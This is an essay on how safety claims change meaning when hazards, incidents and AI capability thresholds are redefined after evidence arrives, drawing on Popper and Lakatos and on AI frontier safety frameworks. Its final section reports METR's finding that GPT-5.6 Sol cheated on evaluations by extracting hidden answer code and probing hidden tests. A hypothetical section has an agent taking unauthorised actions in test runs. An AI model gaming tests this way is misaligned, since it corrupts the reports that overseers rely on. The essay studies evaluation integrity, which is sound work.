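# Redefining hazards, incidents and AI capability thresholds after the evidence is in

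## What a safety claim says and which terms it depends on

A safety claim states that a system is safe in a particular respect, such as that a railway had no serious accidents last year or that an AI model cannot help anyone build a weapon. Whether the claim is true depends on the facts and on how its terms are defined. People sometimes change a definition after unwelcome evidence appears, or when they expect it to appear, and such a change is called a post hoc redefinition. It is not necessarily wrong, because the people who wrote the first definition often knew less than those who later had to apply it.

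A hypothetical firm that runs delivery robots has claimed "no serious incidents this year" on its website since the spring. In September one of its robots knocks over a cyclist, who breaks her wrist and spends a night in hospital. A week later the firm publishes a note explaining that "serious" means an injury that keeps someone in hospital for more than 48 hours, and it leaves the claim on its website.

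Word for word, the firm is claiming what it claimed in the spring. To see what has moved, it helps to take the claim apart:

- The **statement** is the string of words on the website.
- The **definitions** give "serious" and "incident" their meaning.
- The **measurement rule** settles how anyone finds out, for example whether the firm counts from hospital records or from its own operators' logs.
- The **scope** fixes which robots, streets and months the claim covers.
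- The **evidence** is whatever turns up when someone applies the rule within that scope: here, one broken wrist.

The firm changed only the definitions. It could have reached the same result by excluding robots run by a subcontractor, or by counting an injury only if the victim files the firm's own form.

If the firm can produce a manual from January that contains the 48-hour rule, it only published its definition late and has redefined nothing. If no such manual exists, the firm chose its definition when it already knew whether the cyclist's case would count as serious. That is a problem even if "serious" had no earlier definition.

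### Five terms that can move under the same words

A **hazard** is a condition or behaviour of a system that could lead to harm. A worn brake pad is a hazard, and so is an AI model's skill at breaking into computers, even if neither has caused harm yet. Safety policies and laws differ on how bad the harm has to be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the ChatGPT maker's policy on severe risks, defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's and New York's laws on advanced AI set a much lower threshold for "catastrophic" risk, at more than 50 people or more than one billion dollars. A disaster that killed 300 people would meet the states' threshold but not OpenAI's. OpenAI says its wider safety work also covers lesser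 harms, but the meaning of a claim such as "we have addressed the severe risks" still depends on the threshold for "severe".

An **incident** is an event that a rule, law or company counts as a safety failure to be recorded or reported. Unlike a hazard, which exists whether or not anyone records it, an incident depends on a counting rule. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) has a typical rule for AI, under which an event counts if it directly or indirectly causes consequences such as physical injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or property loss. If an AI agent escapes its test environment and an engineer stops it before it does any damage, the event would probably not count under such a rule, but it would count under one that included near misses. A company that switched from the broader rule to the narrower one could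 therefore report fewer incidents without changing its system or its engineers.

A **capability threshold** is a level of ability in an AI model at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards or a stronger safety argument. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. That date matters more than it seems to. Imagine that a developer moved the baseline to the tools of 2026. The model would be exactly as able as before, but its *added* help would shrink, because the tools on the other side of the comparison have improved. "Below High" could become true again without anyone retraining or retesting anything. (The move is hypothetical.)

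Thresholds also differ in kind. OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the extra harm to expect from it, so, as Anterola and colleagues point out, one and the same model can meet OpenAI's High level without triggering DeepMind's. They propose expected harm as the common currency for misuse. For each route of attack,

E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm done by a success. The harm that AI adds is the difference between this figure with AI and without it, summed over all routes. They then multiply by a factor for the way the developer releases the model: 1 for access through a public interface, less for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download the model and strip out its protections. With invented figures, a model that adds 0.8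 billion dollars of expected harm a year behind a public interface stays under a limit of 1 billion. Give the downloadable version a factor of 1.5 and it adds 1.2 billion. "Below the limit" is true of one release and false of the other, which is why the scope belongs to the claim.

**Required safeguards** are the protections that a policy attaches to a capability threshold, such as tighter security against theft of the model or monitoring for misuse. A developer can lower the requirement and still truthfully say "we apply the required safeguards". Sometimes it can do this without editing the policy, because the wording is open to interpretation. OpenAI, for example, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and readers can disagree about what is sufficient. Such vague wording is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray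 and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn largely from older high-risk industries. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would tolerate, often because they relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

A **safety case** is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Stelling and colleagues list the usual forms for AI. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model might do it but claims that the protections around it would prevent harm. In an alignment argument, the developer claims that the model is unlikely to try. All three can lead to the conclusion that the system is "acceptably safe", but each is open to different evidence. If the model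 carries out a successful attack in a test, that refutes an inability argument but not a control argument, which is weakened only if someone gets past the protections. A developer may be right to switch from an inability argument to a control argument as its models improve, but a test result that would have refuted its old safety case may then leave the new one intact.

### Frontier safety frameworks

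In AI, most of these terms get their working definitions from frontier safety frameworks, the policies that developers publish on severe risks from their most capable ("frontier") models. The first framework appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more have since done the same. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by over 100 experts, counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine leading developers in July, and three of them, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, had no published framework.

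The core of a framework is a commitment to apply certain safeguards if a model has a certain capability, which Bengio and colleagues call an if-then commitment. In their example, the developer commits to enhanced security, controls on release and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most frameworks cover such weapons, cyberattacks and models that act on their own. Most also use similar methods, such as tests for dangerous abilities and "red-teaming", in which testers attack the system to find its weak points. They differ on where the tiers lie, how often to test, and how much margin to leave between a worrying test score and the threshold.

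METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine include capability thresholds, nine include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. All twelve include provisions for updating the policy.

The developer normally decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, every covered model first goes through automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance as signs that the model may have reached the real threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results with all the other evidence in what the company calls a holistic judgment, and it can ask for deeper study before making a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the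 decision. A high score is therefore evidence that a model has crossed the threshold, but isn't enough to establish it. This is sensible when the test is poor, but it also lets the company interpret the results of a good test in its own favor. An outsider will struggle to tell which has happened because, as Anterola and colleagues note, companies often rely on internal tests that nobody else can run.

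A developer may also be unable to confirm or rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. It gathered more evidence and, on 1 September, designated Astra its first model at that level in *Path to Astra*.

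Developers also revise their rules often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from February 2026 or later. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced the third version of Google DeepMind's framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting its rules after Astra had come near the Critical level. Frequent revision can be reasonable, since the first versions dealt with models that did not yet exist. The difficulty is that the same company writes the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and can change the threshold before the next model arrives. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened between versions without clear justification. They argue that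 without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is adapting its commitments or retreating from them.

Legislators have begun to set minimum requirements for this arrangement, though developers still write their own frameworks. Under California's Senate Bill 53, large frontier developers must publish a framework, comply with it and describe their thresholds. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to a million dollars per violation, but what counts as a violation remains unclear. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks, and no standard audit.

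### What post hoc redefinition is not

A company can change a definition without lying about the facts, though people easily confuse the two. The robot firm could redefine "serious" and still be entirely truthful about the broken wrist. If it had known about the injury and told reporters that nobody was hurt, it would have lied under any definition of "serious". But a company misleads people if it quietly changes a definition and keeps repeating the old sentence to those who still understand it in the old sense, even if every word is true under the new definition.

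Correcting a mistaken measurement is different again, because it changes the result and not the definition. If the hospital's records turn out to belong to another patient, the firm should revise its count. In AI such corrections often go against the developer. OpenAI treats the result of any single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound, so a better test may later show that the model was over the threshold all along. Correction is harder to tell from redefinition when a test score stands in for the ability. A developer that raises the threshold score on a cyber test may have learned that the test was too easy to be good evidence about real attacks, or may have decided to tolerate more ability than before. The new score looks the same in both cases, so readers can tell them apart only by checking the developer's reasons and earlier documents.

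A company can also abandon a commitment openly. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a red line, and reviewers for the institute's index spoke of a moving goalpost. Voiding a pledge is still less misleading than redefining a claim, because a redefined claim keeps its old wording and so continues to reassure people. Weakened pledges are harder to classify, since a company that will now pause only if its competitors do too can still say that it has promised to pause.

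### Four things that can become of the earlier claim

After a definition changes, a claim made under the old one may be refuted, untested, indeterminate or replaced. It is *refuted* if evidence scored under its original definitions contradicts it. It is *untested* if nobody used those definitions to score evidence that could have contradicted it. It is *indeterminate* if somebody examined the evidence but the original definition was too vague, or the test too weak, to decide. It is *replaced* if its maker now asserts a claim with different definitions instead, and a replaced claim can also have any of the other three statuses. If no January manual is found, the robot firm has replaced its claim, and the old one is probably indeterminate, because nobody had settled what "serious" meant when the firm posted it.

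## Popper's rule on changed definitions and what later philosophers made of it

Scientists also change definitions when evidence counts against a theory, and philosophers have argued since the 1930s about when this is acceptable. The best-known rule comes from the chapter *Falsifiability* in Karl Popper's *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). Popper held that a theory belongs to empirical science only if some possible observation would contradict it, and he called such observations the theory's potential falsifiers. A report of a black swan is a potential falsifier of "all swans are white", while "it will rain tomorrow or it won't" has none.

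His opponents in that chapter are the conventionalists, who regard the laws of nature as definitions that scientists have chosen. On their view, physicists call a clock accurate only if the movements it times obey the laws of mechanics, so any clock that seemed to refute those laws would count as inaccurate. Popper thought this position was consistent. He also granted that anyone can escape a refutation, for example by "changing ad hoc a definition" (quoted in Alan Forrester's blog post *Popper vs Conventionalism*). The logical form of a theory therefore can't show whether it is empirical. That depends on what its defenders do when a test goes against it, so Popper asked them to decide in advance never to rescue it by certain means.

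### Four ways to save a theory

Popper listed four of these means, which he called conventionalist stratagems, and gave a rule for each.

A defender can add an ad hoc hypothesis, an extra assumption that absorbs the awkward result. Popper accepted such an assumption only if it makes the theory easier to refute than before. He approved of Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, which bars two electrons in an atom from sharing the same state. He rejected the contraction hypothesis of FitzGerald and Lorentz, under which moving bodies shrink by just enough to explain why Michelson and Morley had failed to detect the earth's motion through the ether. (In a later footnote he conceded that the contraction hypothesis does have testable consequences, though it is less testable than relativity.)

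A defender can also doubt the observer and dismiss the result as badly supported or even dishonest. Popper answered that if other people can repeat the experiment, critics must accept the result or produce a counter-experiment, but he let them dismiss a single unrepeatable measurement as an error. Or a defender can doubt the theorist and say that somebody cleverer will one day derive the awkward result from the old theory. Popper thought everyone could ignore such a bare promise.

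Popper allowed scientists to change a definition if the change is useful, but held that they have then modified the theory, which must be "re-examined as if it were new". Many words, including his examples "movement" and "mass-point", have no explicit definition, and people learn their meaning from use. Popper forbade surreptitious changes in how these words are used.

The robot firm shows why he wanted a fresh examination. Suppose that its January manual had defined a serious injury as any overnight stay in hospital. Let F be the set of events that would contradict "no serious incidents" under the manual, and F′ the set that would contradict it under the 48-hour rule. Every stay of more than 48 hours is also an overnight stay, but not the other way round, so F′ is a proper subset of F:

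F′ ⊂ F

The cyclist's one night in hospital belongs to F but not to F′, so it contradicts the old claim but not the new one. There is no paradox, because these are two different claims. The new claim is weaker, since fewer events could contradict it. If the firm had instead started to count every injury that needs a doctor, F′ would have been larger than F, and the new claim would have been riskier than the old one.

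The cyclist's case is no test of the new claim, because the firm chose 48 hours with that case in view.

### Euler's formula and the hollow cube

Imre Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, took the problem into mathematics, where readers can follow each change of definition exactly. He wrote the work as a conversation between a teacher and pupils, with footnotes to show that real mathematicians had made many of the same moves. The class is discussing polyhedra, solids with flat faces such as cubes and pyramids. Leonhard Euler had noticed in 1750 that if V is the number of corners, E the number of edges and F the number of faces, then

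V − E + F = 2

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. For a pyramid with a square base, the sum is 5 − 8 + 5, which is also 2.

The teacher offers a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy. If the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber, we can cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on the blackboard. One face has gone, so V − E + F should now be 1. We then draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the sum does not change. Next we remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so the sum again stays the same. The last triangle has 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, so the original sum must have been 2.

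A pupil called Alpha then describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces:

16 − 24 + 12 = 4

Another pupil, Delta, replies that the hollow cube is a monster, not a polyhedron. Until now "polyhedron" has meant a solid bounded by polygons. Delta says it means a surface made of polygons, so the hollow cube is really two polyhedra, one inside the other, and each obeys the formula. Alpha then offers two triangular pyramids that share an edge, which form one surface with a sum of 6 − 11 + 8 = 3. Delta adds that exactly two faces must meet at every edge. Alpha produces a picture frame, for which the sum is 0, and Delta adds a clause about cross-sections that excludes it. Delta presents each addition as part of what the word has always meant.

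Lakatos calls redefining a term to exclude counterexamples "monster-barring". In his dialogue, the pupil Alpha asks why another pupil, Delta, doesn't simply define a polyhedron as anything for which V − E + F = 2. The formula could then never be refuted, but nobody could learn anything about shapes from it. In the footnotes, Lakatos traces this definition to the mathematician Richard Baltzer, and shows Ernest de Jonquières defending Euler's formula before the French Academy in 1890 much as Delta does. When a pupil refutes one step of the teacher's proof, the teacher says he could save face by claiming to have meant something narrower, but that intellectual honesty forbids sentences starting with "I meant".

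The second part of *Proofs and Refutations* offers better responses. A pupil called Beta admits that the original conjecture is false and restricts it to polyhedra without cavities, tunnels or "multiple structure". When the teacher doubts that this list of exceptions is complete, Beta restricts the conjecture further, to convex polyhedra, those with no dents. This is honest because Beta changes the conjecture's wording along with its meaning. But the teacher objects that Beta is searching for exceptions blindly, and that the second restriction excludes many dented shapes for which the formula holds.

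The teacher prefers to find out which step of the proof the counterexample breaks. If someone cuts a face out of the rubber picture frame, the rest won't lie flat. He therefore makes that step a condition, and claims the formula only for "simple" polyhedra, the ones that can be stretched flat after losing a face. Alpha attacks the new claim at once. A small cube sitting on top of a larger one is simple in this sense, yet it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 11 faces:

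16 − 24 + 11 = 3

The ring-shaped face around the base of the small cube causes the problem this time, because a single diagonal doesn't cut a ring in two. The teacher adds a second condition to exclude such faces, and the pupils look for the next counterexample.

This is close to what Popper asked for. The class openly changes the claim, tests it as a new one, refutes it and changes it again, and the pupils learn something about shapes from each failure. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) points out that the property they arrive at was worth finding because it marks off the polyhedra that can be deformed into a sphere. On that account, changes made for good reason are something to celebrate.

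The philosopher Gregory Currie puts the difference between the two claims into logical notation. The original conjecture is

∀x (Px → Qx)

which means that for any x, if x is a polyhedron (P), then the formula holds for x (Q). The improved theorem is

∀x (P′x → Qx)

where P′ contains the conditions taken from the proof. The hollow cube is P without being Q, so the first claim is false, and it stays false however well the second one does. A monster-barrer in effect writes P where he now means P′. Lakatos adds that this can hide a real improvement: Delta's narrower concept may belong to a better theorem, but nobody who reads the unchanged sentence can see it.

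### A change should predict something new

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, extended the idea from mathematics to science. He thought every scientific theory has known counterexamples from the day it appears, so scientists who dropped a theory at each counterexample would have no theories left. He therefore judged a series of versions instead of a single theory. A change is progressive if the new version rules out more than the old one and some of its new implications turn out to be right. Otherwise, it is degenerating. Lakatos classed as degenerating the "linguistic reinterpretation" that removes a contradiction by making the theory claim less, and he explicitly linked it to Popper's stratagems and to his own monster-barring.

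His discussion of a nineteenth-century theory in chemistry shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart at the time. William Prout had proposed that all atoms are built from hydrogen atoms, so every pure element should have an atomic weight that is a whole number of hydrogens. Jean Stas measured chlorine at about 35.5. A supporter of Prout could reply that the chlorine wasn't pure, even though chemists had put it through every purifying procedure they knew. That sounds exactly like Delta. But physicists discovered in the twentieth century that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights very close to 35 and 37, in a ratio of about three to one:

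0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 37 = 35.5

A stricter meaning of "pure" turned out to be right. It differed from monster-barring because it implied that some further process would split chlorine into parts with whole-number weights, which people could check.

Lakatos's test fits safety terms only loosely, because a regulator may choose a 48-hour cut-off for convenience and intend no prediction by it. But the test does show that the robot firm's note lacks a prediction, since the 48-hour rule alone doesn't imply which injuries a safety improvement would prevent. If the firm had found, for example, that brake failures led to long hospital stays and riders swerving in surprise led to short ones, it could have based its definition on that difference. The definition would then imply that better brakes prevent the first kind of injury and leave the second as common as before.

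### No true Scotsman, and why honest people make the same move

The English philosopher Antony Flew named the everyday version of monster-barring "no true Scotsman". In his *Thinking about Thinking* (1975), a Scot named Hamish McDonald reads about a sex criminal in Brighton and says that no Scotsman would do such a thing. The next day he reads about a worse one in Aberdeen. Instead of admitting he was wrong, he says that no *true* Scotsman would do such a thing. The added word gives listeners a chance to notice the change, which they don't get with Delta and the robot firm, whose sentences stay exactly the same.

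Popper later wrote that every theory can be "immunized" against criticism, a word he credited to Hans Albert (quoted in lecture slides by Ondráček, 2021). In *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms*, Boudry and Braeckman (2011) use "immunizing strategies" to mean arguments brought in from outside a belief system that make it more or less invulnerable to evidence. They distinguish these from defence mechanisms, which have the same effect but are part of the belief system itself. In safety, a clause that a company adds after an accident would be an immunizing strategy, while a claim that was too vague to fail from the start would be protected by a defence mechanism.

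Neither definition mentions a motive. Some people shift their meaning on purpose. Boudry and Braeckman describe the skilled pseudoscientist who switches between versions of a theory and accuses critics of misrepresenting it. They borrow Nicholas Shackel's comparison with a medieval castle, whose owner enjoys the open land (the bailey) in peacetime and withdraws to the stone tower (the motte) when attacked. A company might likewise say "our product is safe" in its advertisements and "our product meets the standard" in court. But Boudry and Braeckman also cite a well-known psychological finding that people who have settled on one reading of a vague statement struggle to see others. A manager at the robot firm who reads "serious" narrowly in September may sincerely believe that she read it that way in the spring.

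The same thing happens to Alpha, who mocks Delta through most of the lesson but comes to believe in the improved theorem. The pupil Gamma then confronts him with a cylinder, which has no corners, two edges and three faces, so the sum is 0 − 2 + 3 = 1. Alpha calls the cylinder a joke, not a counterexample. When he later says that the theorem had contained a hidden assumption all along, Gamma accuses him of rewriting history. Alpha is acting in good faith, because now that he believes the theorem, a counterexample looks to him like a mistake by whoever proposed it.

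Asking whether a claim now rules out less than it once did is usually more productive than asking whether its maker was sincere. Readers can often settle the first question by comparing old and new documents, but they have hardly any way to settle the second.

### Objections to the rule

The French physicist Pierre Duhem and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that no claim can be tested on its own. Thornton (2007) explains in *Popper, Basic Statements and the Quine-Duhem Thesis* that contrary evidence bears on a whole body of assumptions, so people can keep the theory they like and revise something else. Lakatos illustrates this with an imaginary test of a theory of gravity on satellites of a distant radio star. The Jodrell Bank observatory reports positions that contradict the theory, but those positions depend on a theory of radio-optics, so astronomers can reject that theory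 instead of the theory of gravity.

Popper replied that people can challenge the background assumptions too, and can often work out which one is at fault. Thornton doesn't think this is enough. Popper also held that scientists must decide which observation reports to accept, since experience alone never proves them, which would mean that no refutation is ever final. Lakatos suggested that scientists should try replacing each of the conflicting theories in turn, and perhaps both together, and keep whichever combination adds the most confirmed content.

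Thornton's criticism seems right, but it weakens the idea of a conclusive refutation more than it weakens the rule about definitions. Evidence can refute the robot firm's claim only on the assumption that the hospital's records are accurate and that the robot belonged to the firm. The firm is free to check either assumption. If it revises the definition instead, it has changed its claim, and the new claim needs its own examination. Because any part of a system can be altered, there is good reason to record which part was.

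A second objection is that the old definition often didn't cover the case. Friedrich Waismann, an Austrian-born philosopher, argued in 1945 that most of our concepts have an "open texture", meaning that no definition foresees every situation. If a cat grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after it had died, we couldn't decide from our present use of "cat" whether to keep calling it one. Someone who then makes a ruling is filling a gap, not going back on the old definition. Lakatos's teacher similarly observes that people often start arguing about definitions only when counterexamples emerge. He had never defined "polyhedron" because he assumed that everyone could recognise one. On this view, Delta was entitled to his ruling about the hollow cube.

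The objection succeeds for cases that really are new. An event can't refute or support a claim whose terms left that event undecided, and whoever then rules on the event has started to use a more precise claim that still has to be tested. But open texture doesn't excuse a company from deciding foreseeable cases, and a collision with a cyclist is about the most foreseeable accident for a firm that runs robots in city streets. If the firm had logged an overnight hospital stay as "serious" the year before, its own practice had already settled that the word covers such stays.

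Popper's rule requires a fresh examination after a definition changes, but that examination can use old evidence. This answers the remaining objection, which is that good science constantly improves its definitions and couldn't progress if each improvement wiped out all earlier evidence. Cubes, prisms and pyramids supported Euler's conjecture, and they also support the improved theorem because they meet its conditions, so nobody has to count their edges again. The robot firm can likewise apply the 48-hour rule to its old accident reports, provided that it recorded how long people stayed in hospital. Those reports are weaker evidence if the person who chose 48 hours had already read them.

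Popper's rule still holds after these objections as a limit on what people may infer from a changed definition. They may redefine a term whenever the new meaning is useful, but they may not conclude that the old claim was true, or treat the new one as tested, merely because the counterexample no longer applies. This limit is enough to support a procedure for safety claims, but such claims differ from scientific theories in a way that neither Popper nor Lakatos had to consider.

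### Acting before the retest

Prout's supporters waited about a century for an answer, and the delay did little harm. Popper wanted scientists to test a rescued theory afresh, but he had no need to set a deadline. Lakatos defended patience, arguing that scientists should not discard a theory until they have a better one. He quoted Popper's admission that some stubbornness is useful, because people who give up a theory too early never find out how strong it was.

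People rely on a safety claim from the day they hear it. Cyclists share the road with the robots, and a city decides whether to renew the firm's licence, before the new version of the claim has been tested. The first test may be further accidents. The city can also stop relying on the claim without having a better theory of delivery robots, so Lakatos's argument for holding on to a theory gives it no reason to wait.

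A single event also counts for more against a safety claim than against a scientific theory. Popper considered a theory falsified only once someone had found a reproducible effect that contradicted it, not after a stray occurrence. "No serious incidents this year" covers a fixed period. If the January manual counts an overnight hospital stay as serious, one such stay after a robot hits a cyclist makes the claim false, even if nobody can reproduce the collision. A city that has to decide on the licence this week then has an old claim that the evidence contradicts and a new one that nobody has tested.

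## Refuted, untested or replaced: how to tell what a redefinition did to the earlier claim

The city can sort out the robot firm's two claims by dealing with them one at a time. Let D0 stand for the definitions in force when the firm made its claim, along with the measurement rule and scope that belonged to them, and let D1 stand for the definitions it adopted later. The procedure has four steps:

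1. Write out the earlier claim with D0 spelled out in it.
2. Score the evidence under D0, including any evidence that D1 would exclude.
3. Decide whether the earlier claim is refuted, untested or indeterminate. (If it passed a fair test under D0, there was nothing for a redefinition to rescue.)
4. Only then turn to the claim under D1. Treat it as a separate claim, and look for evidence that nobody used to choose D1.

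The answer at step 3 stands even if the firm has since replaced the old claim with the new one.

The order matters because a new definition often determines what people see. If the firm's next safety report lists only hospital stays of more than 48 hours, someone who starts from that report won't learn about the cyclist.

Whether the evidence refuted the claim depends on what the firm claimed, what its words meant at the time and what then happened. A definition adopted in September changes none of these, so it can't undo a refutation. Only a discovery about the past could do that, such as a mix-up in the hospital's records or a January manual that already contained the 48-hour rule.

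The firm might object that D0 was a bad definition. Perhaps it counted every overnight stay, including that of a man with a bruised knee whom the hospital kept until morning because the last bus had gone. His stay still makes the firm's original claim false, though it hardly shows that the robots are dangerous. A safety claim can be refuted even if the system is fairly safe. The firm can admit that its claim was false as worded, propose a better one and offer evidence for it.

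A redefinition leaves the earlier claim untested in only two situations. In the first, the firm changes the definition before anyone has run a real test under D0, meaning one with a decent chance of exposing the claim if it was false. In the second, a test took place but nobody can now score the results under D0, for instance because the firm recorded only whether each injury lasted more than 48 hours and discarded the other details. If the records survive but nobody has scored them, the remedy is to score them. Finding that a claim was untested doesn't clear the firm, because it means the firm was reassuring people without evidence.

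If D0 is vague, there may be no definite answer to whether the earlier claim was true. But some evidence contradicts even a vague claim on every reasonable reading. For example, a death would refute a claim of "no serious incidents" even if "serious" was never precisely defined.

### Forty runs of an AI agent

A hypothetical developer sells an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. It claims that in its test environment the agent takes an unauthorised action in at most 5% of runs. D0 defines an unauthorised action as any action that the written test plan doesn't permit, whatever the cause. The developer carries out 40 runs and finds at least one such action in ten of them:

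10 / 40 = 25%

The claim is refuted. If it was about these 40 runs, the division is enough. If it was about the agent's long-run rate, the ten bad runs might in principle be bad luck, so it is worth checking how much luck that would take. If each run independently has a probability p of containing an unauthorised action, the chance of exactly k bad runs in 40 is

P(k) = C(40, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(40 − k)

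where C(40, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of 40. With p at 5%, ten or more bad runs would turn up about twice in 100,000 such tests. Three bad runs would have been a different matter. That is 7.5%, which is over the limit, but an agent with a true rate of 5% has three or more bad runs in about a third of tests. A claim about the long-run rate would then be indeterminate because the test was too weak.

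The developer now looks into the ten bad runs and blames eight of them on errors in the set-up of the test. It adopts D1, under which an action doesn't count if a set-up error led to it. Two bad runs remain, and it announces that the agent meets the limit:

2 / 40 = 5%

If D0 had left open whether actions caused by set-up errors count, the result would be 25% with them and 5% without, and the old claim would be indeterminate. But if the developer could blame only four of the ten on set-up errors, excluding those four would still leave six, or 15%, and the claim would fail on either reading.

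In the example, D0 was clear and the old claim is refuted. That leaves the new claim, and the question of how much the figure of 2 in 40 supports it. A likelihood ratio gives a measure. It compares how probable a result is if the claim is true with how probable it is if some rival account is true. Here the rival is that the set-up errors made no difference and the agent really does misbehave in 25% of runs:

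LR = P(pass | true rate 5%) / P(pass | true rate 25%)

Readers update their opinion by multiplying their prior odds on the claim by this ratio. Suppose, at worst, that the developer would have kept finding excuses until only two bad runs were left, whatever the data. It was then certain to pass whether the claim was true or false, so the ratio is 1 / 1 = 1, and "we pass under D1" should leave everyone's opinion unchanged.

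The developer can do better by writing D1 down, repairing the set-up and carrying out 40 fresh runs. If the true rate is now 5%, the chances of no, one and two bad runs are

0.129 + 0.271 + 0.278 ≈ 0.68

If the agent still misbehaves in 25% of runs, they are

0.00001 + 0.00013 + 0.00087 ≈ 0.001

The ratio of the unrounded sums is close to 670, so a sceptic who had put the odds at ten to one against the new claim should now put them at about 67 to one in favour. The old claim is still refuted, because it covered the test environment as it was, including its errors.

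These figures are idealised, partly because few developers would excuse everything. If this one had only an even chance of finding enough excuses when the true rate was 25%, and was sure to pass when it was 5%, the ratio for its first announcement would be 1 / 0.5 = 2, which is weak evidence but not worthless. Outsiders can rarely quantify a developer's chance of finding enough excuses.

The comparison also considers only rates of 5% and 25%. An agent that misbehaves in 10% of runs has two or fewer bad runs about 22% of the time, so a pass is only about three times as likely at 5% as at 10%. A pass is even weaker evidence if the developer repeats the test and publishes only the best result. If the true rate is 10%, three separate tests of 40 runs will produce at least one pass 53% of the time.

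The ratio of 670 also depends on the runs being independent, which is often untrue if they share tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the testing organisation METR, reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. When an agent is this consistent, ten runs of one task reveal little more than a single run would, so forty runs of four tasks would be much weaker evidence than the ratio suggests.

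Some statisticians would say it doesn't matter when the developer chose D1. They accept the likelihood principle, according to which the evidence for a hypothesis depends only on how probable it makes the observed data. If the eight exclusions are correct, exactly two bad runs in 40 favour a rate of 5% over one of 25% by about 320 to 1, and on this view that holds whether the developer wrote D1 in January or the night before the announcement. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argues against this in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, a 2026 post on her blog, Error Statistics. She calls a test severe if it would probably have given a worse result had the claim been false. A developer that keeps looking for exclusions until it passes hasn't carried out a severe test.

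This is a deep dispute in statistics, but it matters less here than one might expect. The figure of 320 depends on the eight exclusions being correct, and the total of two bad runs doesn't show that they were. Someone who reads the logs of the eight runs may well be able to tell. Outsiders who hear only the total can't check the exclusions, and on either view they should give the total little weight if they think the developer would have announced it anyway.

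### Three rules for the same runs of GPT-5.6 Sol

*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, June 2026) reports the results of one set of runs under three scoring rules. METR was trying to measure the 50% time horizon of Sol, an OpenAI model. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

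To find a model's horizon, METR mostly pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and times them. It normally gives the model six runs at each task, then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time humans took. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) revised the suite in January, increasing it from 170 tasks to 228.

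The trouble was that Sol cheated, and METR detected this more often than with any public model it had tested using the same basic agent software. METR counts it as cheating if a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another, it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR then worked out the horizon in three ways:

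| How METR scored the cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

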